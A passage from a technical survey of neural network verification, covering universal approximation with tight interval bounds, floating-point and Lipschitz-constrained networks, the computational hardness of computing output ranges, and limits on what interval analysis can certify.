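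The list has to include large grid boxes as well as single cells. Suppose a slice should equal 1 on all of [0, 0.2], and the network has one bump for [0, 0.1] and another for [0.1, 0.2]. Each bump is 0 somewhere on the larger interval, so IBP returns [0, 1] for each, [0, 2] for their sum, and [0, 1] after clipping. A separate bump for [0, 0.2] has bounds [1, 1] on that interval. The other bumps can only add to this, so clipping the sum gives [1, 1]. Pointwise approximation doesn't need the larger bumps, because a single input never spans several cells.

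### Where precision is lost

On any box, the target's minimum l lies between two adjacent levels, ξ_p and ξ_{p+1}. IBP returns exactly 1 for every slice up to p − 2, because the target on the box is at least two levels above the bottom of each slice. The lower bound is therefore at least ξ_{p−1}, which is at most two levels, or δ, below l.

Suppose the maximum u lies between ξ_q and ξ_{q+1}. For slice q + 2 and every slice above it, the target is too low for the box to overlap any bump, so IBP returns exactly 0. The upper bound is therefore at most ξ_{q+2}, which is no more than δ above u.

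So only slices p − 1 and p can loosen the lower bound, and only slices q and q + 1 can loosen the upper one. IBP also returns [0, 1] for the slices in between, but the target crosses those slices on this box, so their width is correct. The total looseness doesn't grow with the number of slices, whereas in the networks of straight pieces for the arch, every neuron could add to it.

This proves the theorem when the domain is a box. For other compact domains, the Tietze extension theorem extends the target continuously to a box containing the domain. If the target has several outputs, the construction uses a separate network for each.

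### A worked example

Baader and colleagues illustrate the construction with f(x) = −x³ + 3x on [−2, 2] and a large tolerance, δ = 1.6. The target's range is [−2, 2], which the construction divides into five slices of height 0.8, with levels at −2, −1.2, −0.4, 0.4, 1.2 and 2. On the box [−1, 1], the target rises from −2 to 2, but IBP returns [−2, 1.2] for the network.

The missing 4/5 comes from the top slice. A slice gets a bump only where the target reaches two levels above the slice's lower edge. The top slice's lower edge is at 1.2, so the target would have to reach 2.8, which it never does. The top slice therefore has no bumps and always contributes 0, so the network peaks at −2 + 4 × 0.8 = 1.2. The IBP bounds are exact for the network, so the whole difference between them and the target's range is approximation error.

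This is within the tolerance:

[−0.4, 0.4] ⊆ [−2, 1.2] ⊆ [−3.6, 3.6].

A much smaller network is enough for the classical theorem. Joining the target's values at −2, −1, 1 and 2 with straight lines gives

2 − 4R(x + 2) + 6R(x + 1) − 6R(x − 1),

which has a uniform error of about 1.13. But IBP returns [−10, 10] for this network on [−1, 1], far outside the permitted [−3.6, 3.6].

The network with tight bounds has about 4,700 ReLUs, compared with three for the straight lines. The target's slope is never steeper than 9, so a grid with spacing 1/12 is fine enough. On this grid, the four lower slices need 343, 217, 108 and 2 bumps, or 670 in total, and a bump with one input takes seven ReLUs.

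### The number of bumps

The cost grows quickly with the number of inputs. On [0, 1], a grid with spacing 1/M has M + 1 points. A grid interval is a choice of a left end and a right end that is no smaller, which allows

(M + 1)(M + 2)/2

intervals, including single points. With m inputs, the sides of a grid box can be chosen independently, so one slice may need up to this number raised to the power m.

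Suppose the target never changes by more than the largest change in any one input, and the tolerance is 0.2. Then M = 10 is enough, which gives 66 intervals per input. For five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, there are 66⁵, or about 1.25 billion, grid boxes, although the grid has just 100,000 cells. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the number of grid boxes has more than 1,400 digits. A better construction might use fewer boxes, but Wang and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, no method can build such networks efficiently in general.

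The theorem therefore guarantees only that a suitable network exists. Baader and colleagues explain what this means in practice by applying the theorem to a trained network, which is itself a continuous function. There is then another network that is almost as accurate, and for which IBP computes nearly the same bounds that a complete verifier would find for the original. They conclude that if training doesn't find that network, either the network being trained was too small or the optimizer failed. This conclusion, like a similar remark by Hornik and colleagues in 1989, leaves open whether any practical optimizer would succeed.

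The guarantee also holds for any sound verifier whose bounds are at least as tight as IBP's. Linear bound propagation meets this condition only if the verifier also runs IBP and keeps the tighter of the two bounds.

### Other activation functions

The bumps rely on the ReLU clipping values exactly. Wang and colleagues extended the theorem to activation functions that they call squashable. An activation function t is squashable if t, or a network made of copies of t, computes a function that never decreases and levels off at different values far to the left and far to the right.

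The logistic function and tanh satisfy the first condition directly. The ReLU does not, but if t is the ReLU, t(1 − t(−x)) levels off on both sides. It is 0 up to x = −1, rises to 1 at x = 0 and stays there. The same formula works for ELU, which levels off only on the left, and for softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU. Polynomials can't be squashable, because the interval theorem implies the classical one, which Leshno and colleagues showed fails for polynomials.

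Squeezing a squashable function horizontally makes it resemble a step. The logistic function is within 0.01 of its limits once its input is beyond about ±4.6. If the grid spacing is 0.1 and the step must finish within 0.05 of its center, multiplying the input by 92 is enough.

Two steps then replace the two ramps for each coordinate. The first rises just before the grid box begins, the second rises just after it ends, and their difference is close to 1 inside the box and close to 0 outside. To test all m coordinates together, the network adds the m differences and subtracts slightly less than m. The result is positive if every coordinate is inside, and clearly negative if any coordinate is well outside. A final steep step maps positive results to values near 1 and clearly negative results to values near 0.

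Subtracting two functions of the same input usually loosens IBP bounds. Here the bounds loosen only slightly on any box that lies entirely inside the grid box or entirely outside its neighborhood, because both steps are almost constant there. On a box that crosses the edge, the bounds on the difference can be very loose, but the final step maps them back into [0, 1].

The logistic function never reaches 0 or 1, so Wang and colleagues cut the target into thinner slices, of height δ/3, to compensate for the extra error. Their bumps are also simpler, and one built from ReLUs takes 4m + 2 neurons for m inputs instead of 10m − 3, or 22 instead of 47 for five inputs. The number of grid boxes still grows exponentially with m.

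### Provably robust classifiers

Wang and colleagues also apply the theorem to classifiers. Suppose a continuous function f sorts inputs into two classes, depending on whether its value is below 0.5. Suppose also that f is robust on the box around each image in a finite set, and never equals 0.5 on these boxes. Then, for any squashable activation function, some network using it gives every image in the set the same label as f, and IBP proves the network robust on every box.

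The proof uses a tolerance smaller than the smallest distance between f and 0.5 on the boxes. For example, suppose f is at most 0.3 on some of the boxes and at least 0.6 on the rest. Then f is always at least 0.1 away from 0.5 on the boxes, so a tolerance of 0.05 is enough. The IBP upper bound is at most 0.35 on the first kind of box, and the lower bound is at least 0.55 on the second, so both bounds are on the correct side of 0.5. A similar argument works for more than two classes.

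The result depends on f being robust. The theorem does not show whether a classifier can be both robust and correct on real images.

### Networks in floating-point arithmetic

All these constructions assume exact real numbers, which computers don't use. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, proved a version for networks that use floating-point arithmetic. Their result is stronger in two respects.

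A floating-point program can at best return the target's value rounded to the nearest floating-point number. For any target, continuous or not, Hwang and colleagues construct a network that returns this rounded value for every floating-point input with coordinates between −1 and 1. On every box of such inputs, the IBP bounds equal the smallest and largest rounded values in that box. Later work showed that for some targets, even simple ones, real-valued networks cannot achieve this zero tolerance.

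Zero tolerance is possible because there are finitely many inputs. In single precision, there are 2,130,706,433 numbers from −1 to 1. The real-valued construction loses precision because each bump must fall from 1 to 0 across a gap that contains other inputs. No inputs lie between neighboring floating-point numbers, so a step placed there causes no error at any input. The target function can be discontinuous for the same reason.

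The slices become as thin as possible. Hwang and colleagues list the floating-point numbers in increasing order, z₀ < z₁ < z₂ and so on. For each zᵢ, a subnetwork tests whether the rounded target is at least zᵢ, and the network adds the step from zᵢ₋₁ to zᵢ whenever the answer is yes. On a box where the target's values run from z₅ to z₉, IBP finds that the first five tests always succeed, the next four sometimes do, and the rest never do. Its bounds are then exactly z₅ and z₉. (This describes nonnegative targets, and the general case is similar.)

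This result needed a new proof that avoids overflow and controls every rounding error. Rounding the weights of the earlier networks would not have been enough. Hwang and colleagues point out that the ReLU formula for the minimum fails in floating-point arithmetic. In single precision, for example, 1 + 2⁻³⁰ and 1 − 2⁻³⁰ both round to 1, so the formula returns 0 as the minimum of 1 and 2⁻³⁰. The construction by Wang and colleagues multiplies by numbers that may be too large to store.

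It also uses rounding errors to its advantage, which leads to an odd consequence: the theorem holds even for the identity activation function, which returns its input unchanged. In real arithmetic, a network with this activation function can only multiply by constants and add them, so it computes a linear function plus a constant. In single precision, consider

(x + 2²³) − 2²³

for x between 0 and 1. From 2²³ to 2²⁴, the available numbers are the whole numbers, so the addition rounds to one of them. The result is 0 for every x up to 0.5 and 1 for every larger x. Two additions have produced a perfect step, and steps are what the construction needs. By extending this idea, Hwang and colleagues proved that programs using only floating-point addition, multiplication and constants can reproduce any floating-point program that always halts, takes finite inputs and returns finite or infinite numbers.

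Rounding can also have the opposite effect. Suppose an activation function is constant over the whole range that the computer can represent and rises only beyond it. The function is squashable, so the real-valued theorem applies, but the theorem fails in floating-point arithmetic because the function is constant there. The usual activation functions, including ReLU, GELU, the logistic function and tanh, all satisfy the conditions if the computer rounds them correctly.

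The corollary for classifiers becomes exact too. If a floating-point classifier is robust around certain inputs, some network makes the same predictions on those inputs, and IBP proves its robustness around all of them. This follows from giving each class a target function that is 1 where the classifier predicts that class and 0 elsewhere. These functions are constant on every box where the classifier is robust, and IBP returns those constants exactly.

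This addresses part of the problem that Szász and colleagues raised, that a proof about real numbers may not hold for the running program. But the theorem fixes the number format and the order of the additions, so it does not cover software that adds the same terms in another order. The network can also be enormous. With one input in single precision, there are about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ intervals between −1 and 1, and one test may need a bump for each. With one of the 8-bit formats now used for neural networks, which has 121 numbers from −1 to 1, there are 7,381 intervals.

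### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

The other approach limits how steeply a network's output can change. A function is K-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than K times the distance between two inputs, and the smallest such K is its Lipschitz constant. For boxes, the convenient distance is the max norm, which is the largest change in any one coordinate. If each input can move by at most ε from a midpoint c, the outputs of a K-Lipschitz network n lie in

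[n(c) − Kε, n(c) + Kε].

Once K is known, this certificate takes a single run of the network.

A chain of 1-Lipschitz layers is 1-Lipschitz, so constraining each layer is enough to make the whole network 1-Lipschitz. In the max norm, a linear layer is 1-Lipschitz if the absolute values of the weights in each row add up to at most 1. Multiplying the output by K then gives a K-Lipschitz network. Such constraints can prevent the network from approximating even simple functions. For example, |x| is 1-Lipschitz and equals R(x) + R(−x), but the two output weights add up to 2. Halving them satisfies the constraint but gives |x|/2.

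*Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) cites a proof by Huster and colleagues that no ReLU network with these constraints can approximate |x| to arbitrary accuracy, and proves a related result for Euclidean distance. The result covers networks in which no layer's weight matrix can lengthen a vector and the activation function is 1-Lipschitz, monotonic and applied to each neuron separately. If such a network has slope 1 almost everywhere, it must be linear. No layer can increase the slope, so every layer has to preserve it. A ReLU preserves it only while active, and a network whose ReLUs are always active is linear.

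The GroupSort activation function divides the neurons of a layer into groups and sorts the values within each. Sorting only rearranges values, so it doesn't reduce the slope. With groups of two, for example, a network can compute |x| by sorting x and −x and keeping the larger, with an output weight of 1.

Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks with constrained weights can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function on a compact domain to any tolerance. Their proof adapts the Stone–Weierstrass theorem to show that a family of 1-Lipschitz functions can do this if it meets two conditions. First, the family must contain the maximum and minimum of any two of its members. Second, for any two inputs and any two output values no further apart than the inputs, some member must take those values at those inputs. GroupSort provides the maxima and minima, and a single linear layer can match the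 two values.

The approximation can be built from tent-shaped functions using maxima and minima. For a 1-Lipschitz target f and a grid point c, the tent at c is f(c) minus the distance from x to c. It equals f at c and is never above f. If every input is within h/2 of a grid point, the maximum of all the tents is within h of f everywhere. In the max norm, each tent is itself a minimum of linear functions with slope 1.

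Anil and colleagues also found that the activation function affected how well trained networks fit their targets. The targets were cone-shaped with slope 1, and a perfect fit scored 1. With 512 inputs and three layers, ReLU networks scored 0.46, GroupSort networks with groups of two scored 0.72, and networks that sorted each whole layer scored 1.00.

### A Lipschitz certificate is not a tight range

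If a classifier has a K-Lipschitz bound, each score can change by at most Kε, so the difference between two scores can change by at most 2Kε. The label is safe if the winning score leads by more than 2Kε at the midpoint. Anil and colleagues print the condition as a lead of more than Kε/2, which is too weak. If the scores are x and −x, then K = 1 and the lead at x = 0.3 is 0.6. With ε = 0.4, this lead exceeds Kε/2 = 0.2, but the label changes once x falls below 0. The lead is less than the correct threshold of 2Kε = 0.8.

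The certificate is always 2Kε wide, however little the output varies on the box. For example, the function x(1 − x) is 1-Lipschitz on [0, 1]. Its true range on [0.4, 0.6] is [0.24, 0.25], but the certificate computed from its midpoint value and K = 1 is [0.15, 0.35]. A more accurate network wouldn't narrow this interval, because the calculation already uses the exact function. In the interval theorem, by contrast, the bounds exceed the true range by at most δ on every box, and δ can be arbitrarily small.

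A network with a large Lipschitz constant can also have tight IBP bounds. In the worked example for −x³ + 3x, a bump rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 1/48, so the network's slope reaches at least 38, while the target's slope never exceeds 9 in magnitude. The IBP bounds can still be tight because clipping limits how much each slice can contribute.

If a network satisfies the max-norm constraints in every layer, its IBP bounds are never looser than the Lipschitz certificate. If every neuron in one layer stays within ε of its value at the midpoint, so does every neuron in the next layer, because the absolute values of the weights in each row sum to at most 1. ReLU and sorting preserve this bound. IBP follows the same steps but keeps the actual intervals, which may be narrower.

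For robustness, however, a Lipschitz certificate can be exact. Suppose the target function is the distance from an input to the boundary between two classes, with a minus sign on one side. This function is 1-Lipschitz, and its absolute value at an input is how far that input can move before the label changes. A 1-Lipschitz network within δ of this function certifies at least that distance minus δ. A Lipschitz certificate can therefore be excellent for a classifier even when it describes the range of outputs poorly.

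As Baader and colleagues note, the Lipschitz theorems also cover only Lipschitz functions, whereas their own theorem covers all continuous ones. The square root is continuous on [0, 1] but not Lipschitz, because its slope grows without bound near 0. A K-Lipschitz network, with K at least 1, has an error of at least 1/(8K) somewhere on that interval. Halving the error therefore requires roughly doubling K, which doubles the width of every certificate.

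### Later results on Lipschitz networks

The proof by Anil and colleagues sets no limit on the number of layers. *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (Cohen, Huster and Cohen, 2019) notes that the classical theorem needs only two layers and that no comparable result existed for Lipschitz networks. It gives an explicit construction. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) uses piecewise linear functions to study network size. According to a summary in *Sandwich Slice* (2026), GroupSort networks with constrained weights can represent every Lipschitz piecewise linear function exactly, and there are explicit upper limits on the depth and width needed to approximate other Lipschitz functions.

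ReLUs turned out to be usable after all, with a different kind of layer. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, studied residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. Their layers compute

x − τWᵀR(Wx + b),

where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. Such a layer is 1-Lipschitz in Euclidean distance if W cannot lengthen a vector and τ is between 0 and 2. With two inputs, τ = 2, b = 0 and W = (−1, 1)/√2, the layer returns

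(x₁ + R(x₂ − x₁), x₂ − R(x₂ − x₁)),

which is the larger input followed by the smaller one. One residual ReLU layer can therefore sort a pair, so it can do the work of GroupSort.

Murari and colleagues proved that these networks can approximate every single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a compact domain. In their first version, the opening layer has no explicit limit on its weights, so checking the layers one by one doesn't certify the network. Their second version constrains every layer. It needs only d + 3 neurons per layer for d inputs, or 8 for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, but the number of layers may grow without limit.

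Such theorems are harder to prove for networks with several outputs. In the max norm, a function is 1-Lipschitz exactly when each of its outputs is, and Anil and colleagues extended their theorem to this case. For Euclidean distance, Murari and colleagues showed that their networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with several outputs, but the approximating networks may have Lipschitz constants above 1. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of the field, describes the general case as unknown.

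*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) extends this work to transformers, the networks behind language models. Their standard attention layers, which compare parts of an input by multiplying them together, have no finite Lipschitz constant on an unbounded domain, so the layers have to be changed to obtain one.

Certificates also depend on how one finds K. Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard in general, as *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* (2026) notes, so people usually bound it by multiplying the layers' Lipschitz bounds. The product can overestimate the constant, for much the same reason that IBP bounds can be too wide. For R(x) + R(−x), the layer bounds in the max norm are 1 and 2, so the product is 2, although the function is |x|, whose true constant is 1. Requiring the product to be small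 therefore excludes some networks that satisfy the Lipschitz condition, which makes approximation harder.

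## 2017 to 2026: the computational cost of exact and near-exact bounds

Branch and bound may need exponentially many subproblems to find a network's true range, and the interval theorem's construction may need exponentially many bumps to build a network with tight IBP bounds. Complexity theory gives strong reasons to doubt that either task has a fast general method.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. For example, deciding whether a logical formula can be made true is in NP, because a choice of true and false for its variables that makes it true is a certificate. coNP is the class in which every "no" has such a certificate. Deciding whether a formula is true under every choice is in coNP, because any choice that makes it false is a certificate for "no".

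"Quickly" means in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows like a fixed power of the problem's length. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every other problem in the class. Most researchers believe that NP and coNP are different and that no fast algorithm exists for the complete problems of either.

### A formula as a network

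Katz and colleagues connected verification to these classes by turning formulas into networks. True becomes 1 and false becomes 0. "Not x" becomes 1 − x, and "a or b or c" becomes

1 − R(1 − a − b − c),

which is 0 if all three are 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1. A formula usually consists of several such clauses joined by "and". The network adds the clauses' values, and the formula is true if the total equals the number of clauses.

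Take the formula "(x₁ or not x₂) and (not x₁ or x₂)", which is true when x₁ and x₂ agree. The first clause becomes 1 − R(x₂ − x₁) and the second 1 − R(x₁ − x₂), so the network is

2 − R(x₂ − x₁) − R(x₁ − x₂).

It returns 2 at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and 1 at (0, 1) and (1, 0).

A verifier's box also contains fractional inputs, which can make an unsatisfiable formula look satisfiable. Suppose we add the clauses "x₁ or x₂" and "not x₁ or not x₂", which together require x₁ and x₂ to differ. No assignment now satisfies all four clauses, and the network returns 3 at every corner of the square. But at (½, ½) every clause has the value 1, so the network returns 4, the value it would return for a satisfying assignment.

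Katz and colleagues tried to exclude such inputs by requiring R(ε − x) + R(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε, for a small ε. Every x from 0 to 1 meets this requirement, so it excludes none of them. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) points out flaws in this and another part of the proof and repairs both.

One way to deal with fractions is to have the network subtract, for each input x, the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1, which equals ½ − R(x − ½) − R(½ − x). This lowers the output at (½, ½) from 4 to 3, and no other input gives more than 3.

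The penalty works for any formula with k clauses, each containing three different variables. If some true/false assignment satisfies the formula, the output at that assignment is k. If none does, rounding each coordinate of any input to 0 or 1 gives an assignment that violates some clause. Before rounding, that clause's value was at most the total distance its three coordinates moved, and the penalty subtracts at least this much. The other k − 1 clauses contribute at most 1 each, so the output is at most k − 1.

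The output can therefore exceed k − ½ on the box if and only if the formula is satisfiable. Deciding whether such formulas are satisfiable is 3SAT, which is NP-complete, so deciding whether a network's output can exceed a threshold is NP-hard. The network in this argument has one hidden layer and one output. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem remains NP-hard under these restrictions, and also when the weights and biases can take only three values (one negative, zero and one positive).

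Proving that the threshold problem is NP-complete also requires a short certificate for every "yes" answer. Katz and colleagues used the input itself, but gave no limit on how many digits it might need. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which ReLUs are active. With that list fixed, a linear program finds a suitable input in polynomial time if there is one. Their argument also shows that whenever a suitable input exists, at least one has a reasonably short description.

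Deciding whether a network meets the requirement that its output never exceeds a threshold is coNP-complete, because it is the complement of the NP-complete problem of deciding whether the output can exceed that threshold. If the requirement is false, a short counterexample always exists, although finding it may take a long time. If NP and coNP differ, some true requirements have no short proof in any format that a computer can check quickly.

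### Approximate ranges are also hard

Many NP-complete optimization problems become easy if an approximate answer is good enough. Wang and colleagues examined whether this is true of computing a network's range. Suppose a network's inputs and outputs all lie between 0 and 1, and its true range over the whole input box is [l, u]. The task is to find an interval [a, b] with a within δ of l and b within δ of u, which is the interval theorem's condition for this one box.

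If δ is ½ or more, the task is trivial. The answer a = b = ½ always works, because neither end of the range can be more than ½ away from it.

The task is hard for any tolerance δ below ½. Let g be the formula network with the penalty. The range of R(g(x) − (k − 1)) is [0, 1] if the formula is satisfiable and [0, 0] if it is not. So b must be at least 1 − δ, which is above ½, if the formula is satisfiable, and at most δ, which is below ½, if it is not. Comparing b with ½ therefore solves 3SAT, even when the tolerance is 0.49.

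Allowing an error proportional to the maximum doesn't help either, because an estimate within any fixed factor still distinguishes a maximum of 0 from a maximum of 1. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that approximating the maximum within any factor is NP-hard. For networks with three or more layers, it proves the same kind of hardness for approximating the Lipschitz constant, which a Lipschitz certificate requires.

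Wang and colleagues prove their result for every squashable activation function, and they handle fractional inputs without a penalty. They use a steep activation function so that a variable or its negation counts only if its value is above 0.6. Since x and 1 − x can't both be above 0.6, a variable and its negation never both count, and neither counts when x is ½.

They call the range problem "Δ₂-intermediate", meaning that it is at least as hard as everything in NP and coNP, but no harder than Δ₂. They define Δ₂ as the class of problems that are in both Σ₂ and Π₂. (Textbooks usually use the symbol for a class that may be smaller.) Σ₂ contains problems of the form "is there a u such that, for every v, a quick check succeeds?", and Π₂ contains those of the form "for every u, is there a v such that a quick check succeeds?".

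The range problem fits the definition because [a, b] is the exact range if some input gives a, some input gives b, and every input gives a value between them. The "some" and "every" parts don't depend on each other, so they can come in either order. This upper limit on the difficulty, unlike the lower limit, assumes that inputs have finite precision and that the network runs in polynomial time. Wang and colleagues assume that coNP is not contained in NP to conclude that the problem is strictly harder than the NP-complete ones.

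### Why no cheap conversion exists

Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time program can turn every accurate network into one whose IBP bounds are within 0.49 of the original's true range on every box. If we gave such a program the network R(g(x) − (k − 1)), one run of IBP on its output would show whether the formula is satisfiable. IBP runs in polynomial time, so the whole procedure would solve 3SAT in polynomial time.

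The argument uses only the speed and tightness of the bounds, so it applies equally if IBP is replaced with linear bound propagation, the triangle relaxation or any other polynomial-time verifier. It does not apply to complete verifiers, because they are slow in the worst case. The result rules out a fast method for converting all networks, but particular networks can still be easy to convert, as the hand-written versions of the arch and the hat showed.

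Doing a slow conversion once and reusing the resulting network is unlikely to work in general, because the new network may have to be enormous. We can give the formula network extra inputs that switch clauses on and off, replacing each clause's R(1 − a − b − c) with R(s − a − b − c), where s is 1 for on and 0 for off. Each formula with a given number of variables then corresponds to a box in which the switches are fixed and the other inputs vary. A single network with tight IBP bounds on all these boxes would therefore solve 3SAT for all those formulas. If the size of such networks, including the digits of their weights, grew only polynomially with the number of variables, 3SAT would have polynomial-size circuits, which most complexity theorists consider very unlikely.

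### Few inputs and narrow layers

The formula networks have one input per variable, whereas an ACAS Xu network has only five inputs. A verifier can list all the linear pieces of a network with d inputs, ℓ layers and about n neurons per layer in roughly n^((ℓ−1)d) steps. This is polynomial in n for fixed ℓ and d, but the exponent is large. An ACAS Xu network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, so ℓ − 1 = 6 and the estimate is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹ steps. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, such enumeration is essentially optimal in the worst case if 3SAT requires exponential time.

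Verification can be hard even for networks with narrow layers and a single input. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study deep networks that take one number between 0 and 1 and run once. With one neuron per layer, the output is monotonic and a network with L hidden layers has at most 2L + 2 linear pieces, so verification takes polynomial time. Deciding whether the output can be 0 is NP-complete with four neurons per layer. The complexity for widths 2 and 3 remains open.

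The proof stores a truth assignment as a single number in base 4, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. For two variables, "true, false" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. Numbers whose first digit is 1 lie between 1/4 and 1/2, and those whose first digit is 3 lie between 3/4 and 1. A ReLU network can return 1 on the first interval and 3 on the second, with a straight line across the gap. Binary digits would leave no gap, so the network would have to jump at 1/2.

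For each clause, the network reads the digits one at a time, moving each to the end of the number after reading it. This restores the original number for the next clause. On the formula "(x₁ or not x₂) and (not x₁ or x₂)", the network returns 0 for 5/16, which encodes "true, true", and ¾ for 7/16. This part needs only three neurons per layer, so Bournez and colleagues get NP-completeness at width 3 if the inputs are restricted to valid encodings.

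A fourth neuron carries an error term to handle the numbers between 0 and 1 that are not valid encodings. The term is 0 at every valid encoding. If it is small at some other number, the rest of the network behaves almost as it would at a valid encoding. The final output reaches 0 if the formula is satisfiable and is at least ½ everywhere if it is not.

This construction depends on exact arithmetic. For 10 variables and 40 clauses, one of its constants is 4⁻²⁴⁶², or about 10⁻¹⁴⁸², far below the smallest positive number in double precision. A deployed network with one single-precision input between 0 and 1 has about 1.07 billion possible inputs, so an engineer could run the network on all of them. The theorem is evidence that limiting width won't produce a fast general algorithm, but it is weaker evidence that real one-input networks are hard to verify.

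### Applying the same network repeatedly

A controller runs at every time step, so an engineer may need to know which states a system can reach after many steps. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) studies a simplified version of this problem, in which a network with four inputs and four outputs receives its own output as its next input. The question is whether any starting point in one box ever reaches another box.

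A network of width 4 can provably simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Two of the four numbers hold the machine's memory and current state in base-4 digits, and the third is working space. The fourth becomes positive if the simulation reads an invalid digit, and then stays positive. It must be 0 in the target box, so starting points that don't encode a real computation can't produce a false "yes".

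The difficulty depends on the limit on the number of steps:

| Network of width 4 | Can it reach the target? |
|---|---|
| One pass | NP-complete |
| At most T passes, with T written as T tally marks | NP-complete |
| At most T passes, with T written in binary | NEXP-complete |
| Any number of passes | undecidable |

The notation for T matters because complexity theory measures time against the length of the problem's description. A billion passes can be specified with 30 binary digits, but writing the same number in tally marks takes a billion symbols. NEXP is like NP, but allows exponentially long certificates and checks. NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. "Undecidable" means that no program answers the question correctly in every case, however long it runs.

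Even estimating the worst output to within any tolerance below ¼ is NP-hard, NEXP-hard or undecidable, again depending on the limit in the same way. For smooth activation functions such as tanh and GELU, Bournez and colleagues prove NP-completeness at width 6 for one pass or a limit written in tally marks, allowing a small tolerance around the target.

### Worst cases and trained networks

These results all concern the hardest networks anyone can construct, and training may never produce anything like them. Katz and colleagues made this point alongside their hardness proof. They compared verifiers to the solvers engineers use for large logical formulas, which often perform reasonably well despite an exponential worst case. In their experiments, ignoring unneeded ReLUs cut Reluplex's search space by a factor of ten or more.

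The number of unstable neurons better indicates how hard a particular problem is. Sälzer and Lange note that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded. The bound needs to cover only the ReLUs that a fast method can't prove stable. With 20 of these, a verifier has to solve at most about a million linear programs, and with 300, at most about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Every ReLU in the formula networks is unstable on the full input box, but most of a trained network's neurons may be stable on a small box around an image.

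Bournez and colleagues also say that their worst-case analysis does not explain how solvers behave on trained networks. They leave open how the computation needed for verification depends on the number of unstable neurons, and whether repeated application of a network is easier to verify when the network can't increase the distance between two inputs. Their construction has to increase that distance, because each move along the simulated machine's memory multiplies a number by 4.

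## 2021 to 2022: what interval bounds can never certify exactly

Complexity theory limits how quickly anyone can find a network with tight IBP bounds, and how small such a network can be. Mirman and colleagues proved in 2021 that for some very simple tasks, no network of any size can have exact IBP bounds. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2022) call this a paradox in the journal version, *The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness*, because every dataset has a robust classifier, but some simple datasets have none that IBP can prove robust.

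### Three points on a line

The dataset has inputs −2, 0 and 2, labelled −1, +1 and −1. The sign of a network's output is its predicted label. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so boxes of radius ε around them don't overlap if ε is below 1. Mirman and colleagues ask for a network that IBP can certify on all three boxes for every ε below 1.

One network that really is robust at all these radii computes 1 − |x|:

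1 − R(x) − R(−x).

The network is positive between −1 and 1 and negative beyond them. On the box [−ε, ε], IBP bounds both ReLU outputs by [0, ε] and returns [1 − 2ε, 1], while the true range is [1 − ε, 1]. IBP can therefore certify the middle point, 0, only for ε below ½.

Other networks do better, but none can be certified at every radius below 1. Suppose one could be. IBP is sound, so the network's output is positive everywhere between −1 and 1, and negative just left of −1 and just right of 1. Since the output is continuous, it must be 0 at −1 and 1.

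Because −1 and 1 share the output 0, the paper's central theorem implies that some box [a, b] strictly between them has IBP bounds that contain 0. Let ε be the larger of |a| and |b|, which is below 1. The box [−ε, ε] contains [a, b], and enlarging a box never narrows its IBP bounds, so the bounds on [−ε, ε] also contain 0. IBP therefore fails to certify the middle point at radius ε, which contradicts the assumption.

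### Two inputs with the same output

Suppose every input in a compact set N gives the same output y, and let H be the smallest box containing N. The theorem guarantees a box M strictly inside H whose IBP bounds contain y. "Strictly inside" means that M touches neither end of H in any coordinate where H has positive width.

The network for 1 − |x| shows how this happens. Its two ReLUs output (0, 1) at x = −1 and (1, 0) at x = 1. Both pairs sum to 1, so the network outputs 0. The pair (½, ½) also sums to 1, but no input produces it because one of the ReLUs is always 0. On [−½, ½], IBP gives each ReLU the interval [0, ½], which allows the pair (½, ½), so the output bounds include 0.

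The proof is an induction over the operations that make up a network. For most single operations, M can be a single point:

- Multiplying by a nonzero constant, or copying a value, never gives two inputs the same output. N is then a single point, and M is that point.
- If a ReLU returns a positive y, the input was y, so N is again a single point. If it returns 0, all of N is at or below 0, and so is the midpoint of H.
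- For an addition, N consists of pairs with the sum y. If the first entries run from p to q, the second run from y − q to y − p. The center of H is then ((p + q)/2, y − (p + q)/2), which also adds up to y.

A constant function is trivial, and two networks working side by side on separate inputs can be treated one at a time.

The hard case is a network h whose output feeds another network g. Here g maps every point of h(N) to y. By the induction hypothesis, some box M′ strictly inside the smallest box around h(N) has y in its IBP bounds under g. The next step is to find a box M strictly inside H whose IBP bounds under h contain M′. The bounds for H strictly contain M′ and change continuously as H shrinks, so the bounds for a slightly smaller box should still contain M′. This argument requires positive width in every coordinate, and Mirman and colleagues handle the remaining cases with a second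 induction of the same form.

The theorem applies only when a function leaves a value and later returns to it. The falling ramp R(1 − R(x)) is not invertible, since it equals 1 at every x ≤ 0, yet IBP is exact for it on every box. The 2022 abstract's claim that interval analysis can't be precise everywhere for non-invertible functions is therefore too broad.

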